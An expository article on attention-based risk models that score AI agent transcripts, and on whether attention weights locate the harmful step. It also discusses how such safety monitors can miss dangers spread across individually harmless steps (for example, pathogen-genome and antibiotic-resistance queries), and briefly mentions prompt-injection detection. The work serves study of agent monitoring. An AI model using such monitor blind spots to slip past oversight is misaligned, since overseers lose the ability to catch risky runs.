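# Whether attention weights over an AI agent's steps show what caused a high risk score

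## How attention pooling scores a transcript, and three things its weights might show

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a search engine or an email program, and acting on the results. Its transcript is the full record of one run, with all messages, actions, tool calls and results in order. Transcripts matter for safety because much of what can go wrong with an agent, from a leaked document to a mistaken payment, leaves traces there, but they take a long time to read. The 596 agent transcripts that Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) assembled in *HINTBench* for testing safety auditors average 24 steps each. Developers therefore train risk models, which take in a transcript and return the probability that the run was risky.

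One kind of risk model turns each step of the transcript into a vector, takes a weighted average of the vectors, and computes the risk score from the average. The model learns in training how to weight the steps, and the share a step receives is its attention weight. Because the model produces these weights with every score, people also use them to find the dangerous step, which they take to be the one with the largest weight. Some systems act on the weights automatically. In *PPGuide* (2026), a model with learned attention weights sorts short stretches of a robot's runs into relevant to success, relevant to failure, and irrelevant. A second model learns from those labels and steers the robot away from failure. A risk model's scores can be accurate even when its largest weight is not on the dangerous step, so using the weights this way needs separate evidence.

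### From steps to a score

A step is usually one action together with the observation it returned, such as a search and its results. An encoder maps each step to a step embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers in which steps of similar meaning lie close together. Some developers use a sentence encoder, which takes only the text of a single step. Others run a language model over the transcript from the beginning and use its internal state at the end of each step, so the embedding of step 10 also carries information about steps 1 to 9. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the second method on chains of mathematical reasoning.

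Attention pooling then combines the embeddings. The formulas come from Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*. Let a transcript have $K$ steps with embeddings $\mathbf{h}_1, \dots, \mathbf{h}_K$, each a column of $M$ numbers. The pooled vector $\mathbf{z}$ is

$$\mathbf{z} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k \mathbf{h}_k ,$$

where $a_k$ is the attention weight of step $k$:

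$$a_k = \frac{\exp\{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\tanh(\mathbf{V}\mathbf{h}_k)\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\tanh(\mathbf{V}\mathbf{h}_j)\}} .$$

The matrix $\mathbf{V}$, with $L$ rows and $M$ columns, turns the embedding into $L$ new numbers. The hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh$, maps each number to between −1 and 1. The column $\mathbf{w}$, of length $L$, combines them into one raw attention value for the step. Taking exponentials makes the raw values positive, and dividing each exponential by their sum over the transcript makes the weights add up to one. Training sets $\mathbf{V}$ and $\mathbf{w}$, while the developer chooses $L$. Ilse and colleagues tried 64, 128 and 256 for $L$ and saw only minor differences.

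Suppose a transcript has five steps with raw values 0, 0, 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 1, 1, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 13.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives weights of about 0.08, 0.08, 0.56, 0.21 and 0.08. A plain mean would give each step a weight of 0.20.

Ilse and colleagues also propose a gated version. Their worry was that $\tanh$ is close to a straight line between −1 and 1, which limits the patterns the weights can express. The gated form multiplies each of the $L$ numbers by a second one between 0 and 1:

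$$a_k = \frac{\exp\{\mathbf{w}^{\top}(\tanh(\mathbf{V}\mathbf{h}_k)\odot \mathrm{sigm}(\mathbf{U}\mathbf{h}_k))\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\{\mathbf{w}^{\top}(\tanh(\mathbf{V}\mathbf{h}_j)\odot \mathrm{sigm}(\mathbf{U}\mathbf{h}_j))\}} .$$

Here $\mathbf{U}$ is another learned matrix of the same size as $\mathbf{V}$, $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication, and $\mathrm{sigm}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

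The last part is a linear scorer. In the networks of Ilse and colleagues the pooled vector passes through one linear unit and a sigmoid, which for a transcript gives the risk probability

$$\theta = \mathrm{sigm}(\mathbf{c}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b),$$

with a learned column $\mathbf{c}$ of $M$ numbers and a learned constant $b$. The embedding of a step thus enters the score along with its weight, and a large weight alone does not fix how much the step adds.

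Training needs one label $Y$ for each complete run, 1 for risky and 0 for safe. It adjusts $\mathbf{V}$, $\mathbf{w}$, $\mathbf{c}$ and $b$ together (and $\mathbf{U}$, if there is a gate) to lower the loss $-[Y\log\theta + (1-Y)\log(1-\theta)]$, which is small when the probability agrees with the label. No term in this loss refers to a step, so two sets of attention weights that predict the labels equally well have the same loss, even if one peaks at the dangerous step and the other peaks elsewhere.

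### Why developers pool, and why they learn the weights

Developers accept whole-transcript labels because finer labels cost much more. They can often tell from the outcome that a run failed, but they have to read the run to find the step responsible. Jia and colleagues call step labels from humans "prohibitively expensive". *When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on building early-warning monitors for dialogues and agents, describes labels for single turns as rarely available. Even the benchmark *ATBench* (2026), a collection of safe and unsafe agent runs, has a verdict on every run but no label on any step.

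Language models have made step labels cheaper. In *RIVO* (2026), GPT-4.1 labelled the individual turns of agents that research questions on the web, at a cost of about $1,800 for 29,252 usable examples, or about six cents each. But GPT-4.1 was given the correct answer to each question, and a risky run has no answer key. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest how well a model does without one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.34 out of 100 on average F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) when separating risky runs from safe ones. It scored 36.07 when it had to locate the risky steps and name the exact type of failure, even though a guess within three steps of the right place counted as correct. Step labels of that quality would often be wrong.

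When each run has only one label, the simplest way to combine its step vectors into one is to average them. But averaging dilutes the effect of a single bad step, which contributes only about 4% of the mean in a run of 24 steps. Evidence of failure seems to be sparse. Baidya and colleagues had three language models rate the turns of failed runs from five benchmarks, and only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns, depending on the benchmark, were rated highly relevant to the failure.

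*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) averaged the sentence-encoder embeddings of all steps in an agent's plan and passed the result to three standard anomaly detectors, which learn what ordinary runs look like and flag whatever lies far from them. GPT-5 created the anomalies by inserting one to three wrong steps into ordinary runs. The best detector, a variational autoencoder, reached an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a one-class support vector machine and 0.53 for an isolation forest. Advani's explanation is that averaging dilutes the anomalous steps until the vector of a bad run looks like that of a good one.

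Advani's test set had 1,000 ordinary runs and 836 corrupted ones, so a rule that flagged every run would score about 0.63. Two of the three detectors scored lower than that. Still, the experiment is weak evidence against averaging itself. The detectors were trained without labels for bad runs, and Advani did not try attention pooling on the same data, so the poor scores could be due to the detectors as easily as to the averaging.

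Ilse and colleagues compared the two kinds of pooling on labelled sets of handwritten digits, where a set was positive if it contained at least one nine. With about 50 images per set and only 50 training sets, attention pooling reached an AUC (the chance that a random positive set scores above a random negative one) of 0.967, while mean pooling reached 0.841. With 500 training sets, attention pooling reached 0.995 and mean pooling 0.997. So with enough labels, a scorer can detect a faint signal in an average, and learned weights help mainly when labelled examples are few. They seem to be few in agent safety for now, judging by a benchmark of 596 runs.

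### What the step labels would have to be like

Learning from groups of items when only the group has a label goes by the name of multiple instance learning. Here the transcript is the group and the steps are its items (the literature says "bag" and "instances"). The field rests on a standard assumption. Each item $k$ has a label $y_k$ of its own, 0 or 1, which nobody observes, and the label of the group is the largest of them:

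$$Y = \max\{y_1, \dots, y_K\} .$$

A group is positive if and only if at least one of its items is positive. The digit sets follow this rule by construction, and so does a tissue image that counts as cancerous whenever any patch contains cancer cells.

Reading the weights as pointers to the bad steps depends on this assumption. Ilse and colleagues write that in a positive group, high weights should "ideally" go to the items with $y_k = 1$, so the weights can act as a proxy for item labels. For that to work in a transcript, some steps must be bad in themselves, and training must teach the model to give those steps high weights. There are reasons to doubt both conditions in agent runs.

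*TRACE* (Hong, Wang et al., 2026) distinguishes sparse, delayed and compositional evidence in long unsafe runs. Evidence is sparse when only a few steps carry it, which fits the standard assumption. It is delayed when the consequences appear many steps after the early cue. It is compositional when every step is safe by itself but the combination is dangerous, so all the $y_k$ are 0 and $Y$ is still 1. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang et al., 2026) gives an example from laboratory agents in which one request retrieves a pathogen's genome sequence and the next queries databases on antibiotic resistance. Each request may pass a filter that checks single steps, but together they point towards dual-use synthesis research. The *SciTrace* checker, which judges each tool call together with the calls before it, caught 78.8% of the dangerous tool sequences that an existing step-by-step monitor had missed.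 A pooled score may well be high for such a run, since the average includes information from both requests. But there is no single bad step for the weights to identify, and highlighting the database query would single out a step that many harmless runs also contain.

Omissions cause a similar difficulty. In one failure type that Wang and colleagues define, the agent submits a money transfer that the user requested but doesn't first confirm the account and the amount. The missing confirmation is the error, but it has no attention weight because it isn't a step in the transcript.

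The order of steps can matter too, but plain attention pooling ignores it. Ilse and colleagues assume that the items have no order and don't depend on one another. Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* that the method computes each item's embedding and raw attention value without regard to the other items. If the embeddings come from a sentence encoder, a run in which the agent confirms an account and then pays gets the same score as one in which it pays and then confirms.

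The assumption can also fail in the opposite direction. Jia and colleagues note that language models sometimes reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, which puts a bad item in a group with a good label. The same would happen if an agent deleted the wrong file and then restored it from a backup.

Even when a run contains one plainly bad step, the largest weights may fall on other steps. Jia and colleagues treat each prefix of a chain, meaning everything up to a given step, as an item. Every prefix after an error contains that error, so the final prefix is enough to predict the label of the whole chain. When they trained a model that took the maximum over prefixes, it soon gave meaningful output only for the final prefix and a trivial value for all earlier ones. They expect that attention pooling could similarly put all its weight on the last prefix, though the trial they describe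 concerned the maximum. The problem extends beyond mathematics. Baidya and colleagues' monitor also embeds the whole history up to each turn, so a large weight on turn 12 applies to a vector that covers turns 1 to 12.

Harmless steps that often occur alongside dangerous ones are another source of error. Jia and colleagues prove that their method, which pools error scores for prefixes instead of embeddings, recovers the hidden item labels under suitable settings. The proof assumes a fixed limit on how much more often harmless items appear in positive groups than in negative ones. If a harmless command occurs only in risky runs, no such limit exists. The whole-transcript labels are then consistent with the command being the dangerous step, and more labels of the same kind would not help.

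### Three claims about a highlighted step

The highlighted steps of a transcript are the one or few with the largest attention weights. Someone who points to them may be making a claim about the model, human judgement, or what happened in the world. These claims can be very different, as an invented run shows. In it, a user asks an office agent to send the minutes of a board meeting to Dana in finance.

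| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the minutes | The text, with a table of salaries |
| 2 | Looks up "Dana" and takes the second of two entries without asking | The address of Dana Webb, an outside contractor |
| 3 | Converts the file to PDF with a command that uses administrator rights | The PDF; nothing else changes |
| 4 | Emails the PDF to Dana Webb | Confirmation of delivery |
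| 5 | Tells the user that Dana has the minutes | Nothing |

Suppose the raw attention values are the same as in the earlier example, so step 3 gets 0.56 of the weight and step 4 gets 0.21. The model gives the run a risk score of 0.91, and the highlighted step is the conversion to PDF.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model's score depends on. One way to check this is to remove a step and recompute the score. If the score falls to 0.48 without step 3, but is 0.92 without step 4 and 0.94 without step 2, the highlight is faithful by this test. The model responds to the administrator command, probably because such commands appeared mostly in bad runs during training.

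A human reader would pick step 4, where the salaries leave the company. A highlight is plausible if it agrees with that choice, and this one does not. If the weights instead peaked at step 4 while the score still depended on step 3, every reviewer would find the display sensible. They would not notice that the model wrongly tends to raise the alarm at any administrator command, and the model would miss the next misdirected email that involved no such command.

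The harm began at step 2. If the agent had chosen the other Dana, it could have converted the file and sent the email in the same way, and the user would have got what they asked for. Removing steps from the record cannot establish this. Deleting step 2 may change the score, but the contractor would still have the salaries. The claim is about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. This idea is behind the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the bad outcome.

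Real cases follow the same pattern. Wang and colleagues open with an agent that reschedules a meeting, skips the check on the recipient and sends private notes to the wrong contact, and they stress the gap between where a risk originates and where it shows. *DriftNet* (2026) concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. Its detector uses separate labels for the step where the planted instructions enter and the later steps that they hijack. In one illustration, the instructions enter at step 3 and the hijacked action is step 5. The detector can learn this distinction because its training data have a label for every step, which a model trained with one label per run lacks.

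Which claim matters depends on what the highlight is for. A reviewer who only wants to know where to start reading can use a highlight that is off by a few steps. A developer checking whether the model has learned a shortcut needs a faithful highlight, and a merely plausible one will hinder that check. Anyone who wants to repair the agent, or steer it automatically as in *PPGuide*, needs to know the cause.

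Ilse and colleagues illustrate their method with a set of 13 digits in which the weights correctly highlight all the nines. The three claims hardly differ for digit sets, because a person would pick the nines, a nine makes the set positive by definition, and a model that predicts the label well has little else to depend on. The claims may differ for the office agent's run, so a highlight that passes a test of one claim can still fail the other two.

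## What the arithmetic of pooling says about a large weight

In the office agent's run, the administrator command had the largest attention weight, and removing that step also lowered the score most. In another run, these could be different steps. When the scorer is linear, a short calculation gives the effect of removing any step, and that effect depends only partly on the step's attention weight.

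### The effect of removing one step

The readout of a step is the value the final linear scorer gives to its embedding alone, $s_k = \mathbf{c}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_k$, leaving out the constant $b$ for now. The pooled vector is a weighted average of the embeddings, so the score before the sigmoid is the same weighted average of the readouts:

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k s_k .$$

The risk probability is $\mathrm{sigm}(S)$, which goes up and down with $S$. The product $a_k s_k$ is the contribution of step $k$.

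Now take step $k$ out of the average. In the networks of Ilse and colleagues, each raw attention value depends only on the step's own embedding, so the other steps keep theirs. The sum of the exponentials shrinks to $1-a_k$ of its old size. Each remaining weight $a_j$ therefore grows to $a_j/(1-a_k)$, and the score becomes

$$S_{-k} = \frac{S - a_k s_k}{1-a_k} .$$

Subtracting this from $S$ gives the fall in the score:

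$$S - S_{-k} = \frac{a_k\,(s_k - S)}{1-a_k} .$$

A negative result means the score rises. Adding $b$ back does not change the result, because it shifts the score equally before and after the removal.

Take a run of four steps with a score of 1.4, which is a risk probability of 0.80.

| Step | Weight | Readout | Contribution | Score after removal, other weights rescaled | Score with the embedding set to zero, weights fixed |
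|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −2 | −0.20 | 1.78 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.47 | 1.40 |

Removing step 1, the highlighted step, raises the score to 2.0 and the risk probability to 0.88. Its readout is below the average, so its large weight was holding the score down. Step 2 has the second-largest weight but matters most, since removing it lowers the score to about 0.53 and the probability to 0.63.

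The reason is easier to see if we write the fall as $a_k(s_k - S_{-k})$, the step's weight times the gap between its readout and the average of the other steps. If the readout of step 1 were 2 instead of 1, the whole run would score 2.0, and so would the other three steps alone. Removing step 1 would then not change the score, even though step 1 has 60% of the weight and the largest contribution.

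A small weight is more informative than a large one. Removing a step can't lower the score by more than the step's weight times the distance between the highest and lowest readouts. That distance is 6 in the example, so step 4 could not have moved the score by more than 0.3 with any readout in that range. If a step has a weight of 0.99, the other steps share only 0.01, so the score after removal depends on readouts that hardly affected the original prediction. *PeekKV* (2026), which derives the same removal formula, sets a minimum for the denominator $1-a_k$ to keep the computation stable.

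The last column of the table shows a different intervention, which sets a step's embedding to zero and keeps the weights fixed. The step's readout becomes 0, so the score falls by exactly the step's contribution. For step 1 this lowers the score to 0.8, while removal raises it to 2.0. Removal produces a run without the step, whereas zeroing leaves its weight on a zero vector. Contributions also depend on what counts as zero. If all four readouts were higher by 10 and the constant $b$ were −10, the score would still be 1.4 and every removal would have the same effect, but the contributions would be 6.6, 3.5, 0.8 and 0.5, and step 1 would have the largest.

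Researchers have applied the removal formula to the memory of language models. A language model stores vectors for the tokens (words or pieces of words) it has already processed, and developers drop some of them to save memory. Goel, Park and colleagues (2025) prove in *CAOTE* that dropping a token moves the output of an attention layer by $a_k/(1-a_k)$ times the distance between the token's vector and the weighted average. Earlier methods ranked tokens by attention alone. Adding the distance improved one of them, H2O, by more than 30% on a collection of long-document tasks, and two others also improved. *ValueDiff* (2026) ranks tokens only by how far their vectors lie from the mean, without using attention weights. These models have many layers and their tokens are not agent steps, but the gains suggest that the distance matters in practice.

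### Many weightings, one score

Other weights would also give the example run a score of 1.4. The weights must satisfy two linear equations, one that makes them sum to one and one that fixes the score. These equations are independent unless all readouts are equal. A run of $K$ steps has $K$ weights, so the solutions form a family of $K-2$ dimensions, or 22 for a run of 24 steps. Since the original weights are all positive, small changes within this family keep them positive.

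The alternative weights can look very different. The weights 0.10, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.05 give the example run the same score of 1.4 and highlight step 2. The weights 0.04, 0.35, 0.02 and 0.59 also give 1.4 but highlight step 4, which has a readout of 0 and contributes nothing to the score. Step 3 can never have the largest weight, however, because its readout is −2 and giving it at least as much weight as step 2 would keep the score at 1 or below.

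The count covers one transcript at a time, but a trained model computes the weights of every transcript with the same $\mathbf{V}$ and $\mathbf{w}$, so it does not follow that training could just as well have produced any of these displays. With a sentence encoder, a step has the same raw value wherever it occurs, so the ratio between the weights of two steps is the same in every run that contains both. The ratio of step 1 to step 2 is 2.4 in the original weights and 0.2 in the first alternative. A second run that consists of just those two steps would score 1.88 with the original ratio and 3.5 with the new one. Only one pair of weights both sums to 1 and gives that run its original score, so an attention function that switched to the alternative weights in the first run would change the score of the second.

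Each additional transcript adds an equation, and a more flexible attention network adds adjustable parameters. The data and the network determine whether a second attention function can give different weights but the same predictions across the whole dataset. Finding out requires a search, which researchers have done for text classifiers by training attention adversarially.

### Safe runs, repeated evidence and mixed embeddings

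Ilse and colleagues make the weights sum to one so that the pooled vector does not depend on the number of items. This means that even a safe run has a highlighted step. Adding the same amount to every raw value doesn't change the weights, so a run whose steps all have very low raw values can produce the same display as one whose steps all have high ones. The weights cannot show how dangerous a run is because they only divide a fixed total among its steps.

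Attention weights also depend on the length of the run. The conversion to PDF had a weight of 0.56 in the office agent's run. If the run had 19 more steps of raw value 0, the step's weight would be 0.23. With a fixed threshold between those two weights, the step would count as important only in the shorter run.

*Interpretable and Interactive Deep Multiple Instance Learning for Dental Caries Classification* (Bergner, Rohrer and colleagues, 2021) describes a model whose attention weights don't have to sum to 1. The model looks for tooth decay in X-rays and uses a sigmoid to give each image patch a weight between 0 and 1, independently of the other patches. It multiplies each patch's weight by that patch's probability of decay, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the weights or by 1, whichever is larger. In a healthy mouth, all the weights can be close to zero. On 355 test images,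 the model had a balanced accuracy of 73.6%, compared with 70.7% for the better of two models with ordinary attention pooling. The experiment shows no loss of accuracy from the independent weights, but it doesn't establish a gain, because the confidence intervals overlap and the models also divide the image differently.

Repeated evidence also makes attention weights hard to interpret. A misdirected file may appear in the command that sends it, the confirmation and the agent's closing message. If these steps have similar readouts, moving weight from one to another barely changes the score, so the training loss does little to favor the original act over later mentions of it. Removing steps one at a time can then make all of them look unimportant. Suppose two steps each have a weight of 0.4 and a readout of 4, and the remaining steps have a readout of 0. The score is 3.2. If the remaining weights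 are rescaled to sum to 1, removing either step lowers the score only to 2.67, but removing both lowers it to 0.

Bergner and colleagues treat this insensitivity as desirable. Under the standard assumption of multiple instance learning, one decayed spot makes the image positive, so losing one of two should not matter. Their model behaves that way when both patches have full weight and the same probability. If both have full weight but their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, removing the 0.9 patch lowers the prediction from 0.7 to 0.5. For an investigator, the insensitivity is a drawback because the first occurrence is often the one they need to find.

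The removal formula also assumes that removing a step's embedding from the average removes that step's information. This is true with a sentence encoder. With embeddings from a language model, removing the embedding of the office agent's step 2 leaves traces of the wrong address in the embeddings of steps 3, 4 and 5. Deleting the text of step 2 and rerunning the language model would change all the later embeddings, along with their weights and readouts, so the formula no longer predicts the result.

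In *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, Jang and Kwon (2024) tested two ways of adding context to a model that scores each time point and takes an attention-weighted average of the scores. They used artificial web-traffic curves in which they knew the label of each point, and measured how near the top the model ranked the relevant points, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Without context, the model reached 0.676. They then added context with a recurrent network, which carries earlier points into the representation of later ones. The result fell to 0.523 when the network supplied the input only to the point scores, rose to 0.714 when it supplied the input only to the attention weights, and was 0.620 when it supplied the input to both.

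For a risk model, this suggests computing readouts from single steps and letting context affect only the weights. But the evidence comes from one artificial dataset, and in agent transcripts a readout from a single step can miss what makes the step risky. The email to Dana Webb in step 4 is dangerous because of who she is and what the user asked for, and the text of that step may include neither. A readout of that step alone would then be the same if she were the right recipient.

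### Weights that encode the label

With enough context, an attention layer can encode the model's prediction in the weights themselves. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example. An attention layer could highlight the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one, whatever those words mean. The rest of the model could then classify each text just by checking which end had the weight. Its predictions might be accurate, but the highlighted words would not explain them. Bai and colleagues call this a combinatorial shortcut.

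They tested for it by adding four meaningless tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every film review in the IMDB dataset. The attention layer computed its weights from the whole review but could place them only on these four tokens and the first five tokens of the text. If weights tracked useful content, the added tokens should have received almost none. With simple sum pooling, they received 68.3% of the weight in positive reviews and 93.5% in negative ones. Nearly all of that weight went to "A" in positive reviews and was split among "B", "C" and "D" in negative ones.

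Sum pooling discards the order of the tokens, so the model could not have used position to tell the cases apart. Bai and colleagues suggest that it could do so from small differences in the word vectors. The vector for "A" is slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the vectors for the other three are slightly closer to "bad". The attention layer could compute the sentiment from the whole review and pass it on through the token it weights most heavily.

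The set-up encouraged the shortcut, because the first five tokens of a review seldom show whether it is favourable. The experiment shows that training can find such a solution, but not how often it does so under ordinary conditions. Attention pooling over sentence-encoder embeddings leaves little scope for the shortcut, because each raw value depends on one step. Language-model embeddings leave much more, because the last step's embedding can contain information about the entire run. Training could then give that step a high raw value when the run looks risky and a low one when it looks safe, so its weight would rise and fall with the risk score.

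Bai and colleagues propose two remedies. The simpler one trains the rest of the model with random attention weights, freezes it, and then trains the attention layer. The frozen part does not learn to decode the attention weights, because random weights don't correlate with the label. The other remedy reweights the training examples so that, overall, the attention weights no longer predict the label. With sum pooling, random pretraining cut the added tokens' share to 6.9% in positive reviews and 20.6% in negative ones, and reweighting cut it to 6.5% and 6.7%.

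They also applied both remedies to a method that selects ten words from a review and checks whether a separate classifier gives the same verdict from those words alone. When the selector could use the classifier's verdict, agreement was only 48.8%, about chance for two classes. Random pretraining raised it to 97.1% and reweighting to 94.3%. On images of handwritten digits, however, random pretraining lowered agreement from 94.9% to 66.3%. Bai and colleagues think random selections of pixels are too uninformative to train on. Random selections from a long transcript in which few steps matter might have the same problem.

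### Scoring the steps before adding them up

Developers can change the model instead of reinterpreting its weights, as *Additive MIL* (Javed, Juyal and colleagues, 2022) does for microscope images of tissue. The paper raises four objections to reading attention weights as importance. First, a high weight means only that the image patch may be needed in the later layers. Second, the weight has no sign, so benign tissue that resembles cancer can get a high weight because it is evidence against cancer. Third, the model uses the same weights for every class. Fourth, the weights are computed before the final layers, where patches can affect the output in combination.

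The last objection is that a small weight limits a step's effect only if the scorer is linear, and many models use a scorer with several layers instead. A step with a weight of 0.05 might push the pooled vector past a point where a later layer starts to respond, and the score could jump. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) notes that patches with low attention can contribute substantially in non-linear models.

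If $f$ is the scoring network, attention pooling computes $f(\sum_k a_k\mathbf{h}_k)$. Additive pooling changes the order and scores every weighted embedding before summing:

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f(a_k \mathbf{h}_k) .$$

Each item now has a positive or negative number for each class, and the numbers for a class add up exactly to that class's score. A model that distinguished data leaks from mistaken payments could therefore show separate steps for each.

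Javed and colleagues found that making the model additive reduced its accuracy little or not at all. On Camelyon16, a set of lymph-node slides, the additive version classified 83.0% of slides correctly, compared with 77.3% for the ordinary one, a difference of about seven slides out of 129. The gain was 3.7 percentage points on kidney tumours and 0.3 on lung tumours. They reported no error bars. They also compared two maps from the same additive model with a pathologist's outlines of the cancer. The additive scores matched the outlines better than the attention weights did, but still far from exactly. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map, was 0.42 for the additive scores and 0.36 for the attention weights.

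For a linear scorer without a constant, the change makes no difference, because $f(\sum_k a_k\mathbf{h}_k)$ equals $\sum_k f(a_k\mathbf{h}_k)$. The additive scores are the contributions $a_k s_k$, which anyone with such a model can compute without retraining. Showing these scores instead of the weights would at least rank step 2 of the worked example first.

Additive scores still contain the attention weights, so they keep most of the same problems. Credit for repeated evidence can be split arbitrarily between steps, a step's embedding can include information from earlier steps, and a weight can encode the label. An additive score also doesn't give the effect of removing a step. In the worked example, step 1 contributes +0.60, but removing it raises the score.

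Javed and colleagues make a stronger claim, that an item's additive score is proportional to its Shapley value, a game theory measure of the average change in the score when the item is added, taken over all the orders in which the items could be added. Jang and Kwon object that the proof assumes an item's weighted embedding depends only on that item, when its weight depends on the whole group. An example with two steps supports their objection. Suppose both steps have a weight of 0.5 and their readouts are 1 and 4, so that the score is 2.5 and the additive scores are 0.5 and 2. If the weights stay fixed when a step is absent, these are also the Shapley values. If the weights rescale, as they do when the model receives fewer steps, each step alone scores its own readout. The Shapley values are then −0.25 and 2.75 (with a score of 0 for an empty run), so the first step's value is negative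 although its additive score is positive.

Javed and colleagues acknowledge that an additive scorer can express less than an unrestricted one, though they found no practical case where this mattered. Runs whose steps are dangerous only in combination may be such a case. With a linear scorer, the score is a weighted average of the steps' readouts, so it can't exceed the highest one. If the genome request and the resistance query both have mild readouts, including both raises the score only by leaving less weight for the harmless steps. A high score would need embeddings that already combine the two requests, which brings back the mixing of evidence.

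### What theory says about recovering step labels

According to theorems by Jang and Kwon, a model with enough data to predict well for whole transcripts can still fail to learn the right step labels, depending on how it pools the steps. They call a method learnable for items if, with high probability and enough examples, it comes close to the best possible predictor for every item as well as for the group. Attention pooling and additive pooling do not meet this definition, because the group's information enters each item's prediction through the weighted embedding. Conjunctive pooling does meet it. This method scores the unweighted embeddings and then weights the results, $\sum_k a_k f(\mathbf{h}_k)$, as the web-traffic model does.

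These theorems cannot hold for every scorer. When $f$ is linear without a constant, all three designs compute the same function, so either all three are learnable or none is. The proof for conjunctive pooling also equates the loss of an averaged prediction with the average of the separate losses, which are not equal in general. If two equally weighted items in a positive group have predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, the group prediction is 0.5 and its logarithmic loss is 0.69, but the two separate losses average 1.20. A group score can therefore look acceptable when one of the item scores is badly wrong.

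Their experiments are more persuasive than the proofs. They labeled sets of ten handwritten digits by the combination of digits in them, such as a one but no seven. Attention pooling reached an F1 of 0.84 on the sets but only 0.32 on single digits. Conjunctive pooling reached 0.79 and 0.64. Additive pooling reached only 0.48 and 0.23, which may be the practical drawback that Javed and colleagues did not encounter. But conjunctive pooling also sums separate scores, so the additive form cannot fully explain these low results.

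Jang and Kwon also varied how sharply the weights could peak. As they flattened the additive model's weights, its AUC on single digits rose from 0.77 to 0.85, while its AUC on whole sets barely changed. The model was therefore worst at recovering the labels of single digits when its weights were most sharply peaked, although those weights would be clearest to a reviewer.

Positive results exist under stronger assumptions. *Generalization and Learnability in Multiple Instance Regression* (Applebaum, Badanidiyuru Varadaraja and Giri, 2024) proves the first bounds on the generalisation error of a predictor learned from groups whose numerical label equals the label of one unknown item in the group. A run that fails through one plainly bad step could meet this assumption, but the pair of genome and resistance requests could not.

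## Experiments on attention as explanation in text classifiers

Many different weightings can give one run the same score, but this doesn't show whether a trained network could produce different weights across a whole dataset and still predict as well. Researchers in language processing began testing this in 2019 on classifiers of film reviews, news articles and medical notes. Their classifiers pool over words or sentences with almost the same formula that Ilse and colleagues use, so many of the results are relevant to risk models.

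### Rank correlations and substituted weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and moving the weight to different words should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on seven text-classification tasks and on tasks that involve two texts, such as answering a question about a news article.

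Jain and Wallace's main model is a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text forwards and backwards, so the vector it produces for each word can contain information about the entire text. Attention then pools these vectors. For comparison, they also used an averaging encoder, which transforms each word's vector separately, so no information passes between words before pooling.

They measured a word's importance in two ways. The gradient measure is how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out measure is how much the output changes when the word is deleted and the model runs again. They compared the resulting rankings with the ranking by attention using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings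 and about 0 for unrelated ones.

On IMDB film reviews, the BiLSTM's attention had a mean τ of 0.37 with the gradient measure and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. Without ties, a τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, τ was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. With the averaging encoder, τ was about 0.65 on both datasets.

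Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor leave-one-out is a ground truth, and that the many irrelevant words in a text add noise to τ. But these two measures generally agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either, and noise alone would not explain that.

The correlation is higher for the averaging encoder partly because it doesn't mix words, so a word's attention weight is a factor in both its gradient and the effect of removing it. A τ of 0.65 over all the words in a review doesn't show that the word with the largest weight matters most. Conversely, Jain and Wallace point out that the largest weights could fall on the few words that matter most even where the overall correlation is poor.

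For their second expectation, they shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The change was small for many texts, including some in which a single word had held a large weight. For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights placed on entirely different words. In many texts they found alternatives close to that maximum. For one negative review, the original weights were largest on "waste" and the alternative weights were largest on "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times.

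Hospital discharge notes of patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the attention weights changed the predictions for these notes a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in such notes indicate diabetes almost unmistakably. The same might be true of an agent run with one blatant step.

### What the trained attention layer contributes

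In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiments with substituted weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and chosen new ones for each text separately. An average IMDB review has 179 words and the model outputs a single number, so unsurprisingly, other weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. They proposed four tests, using the same kind of BiLSTM on six of the datasets.

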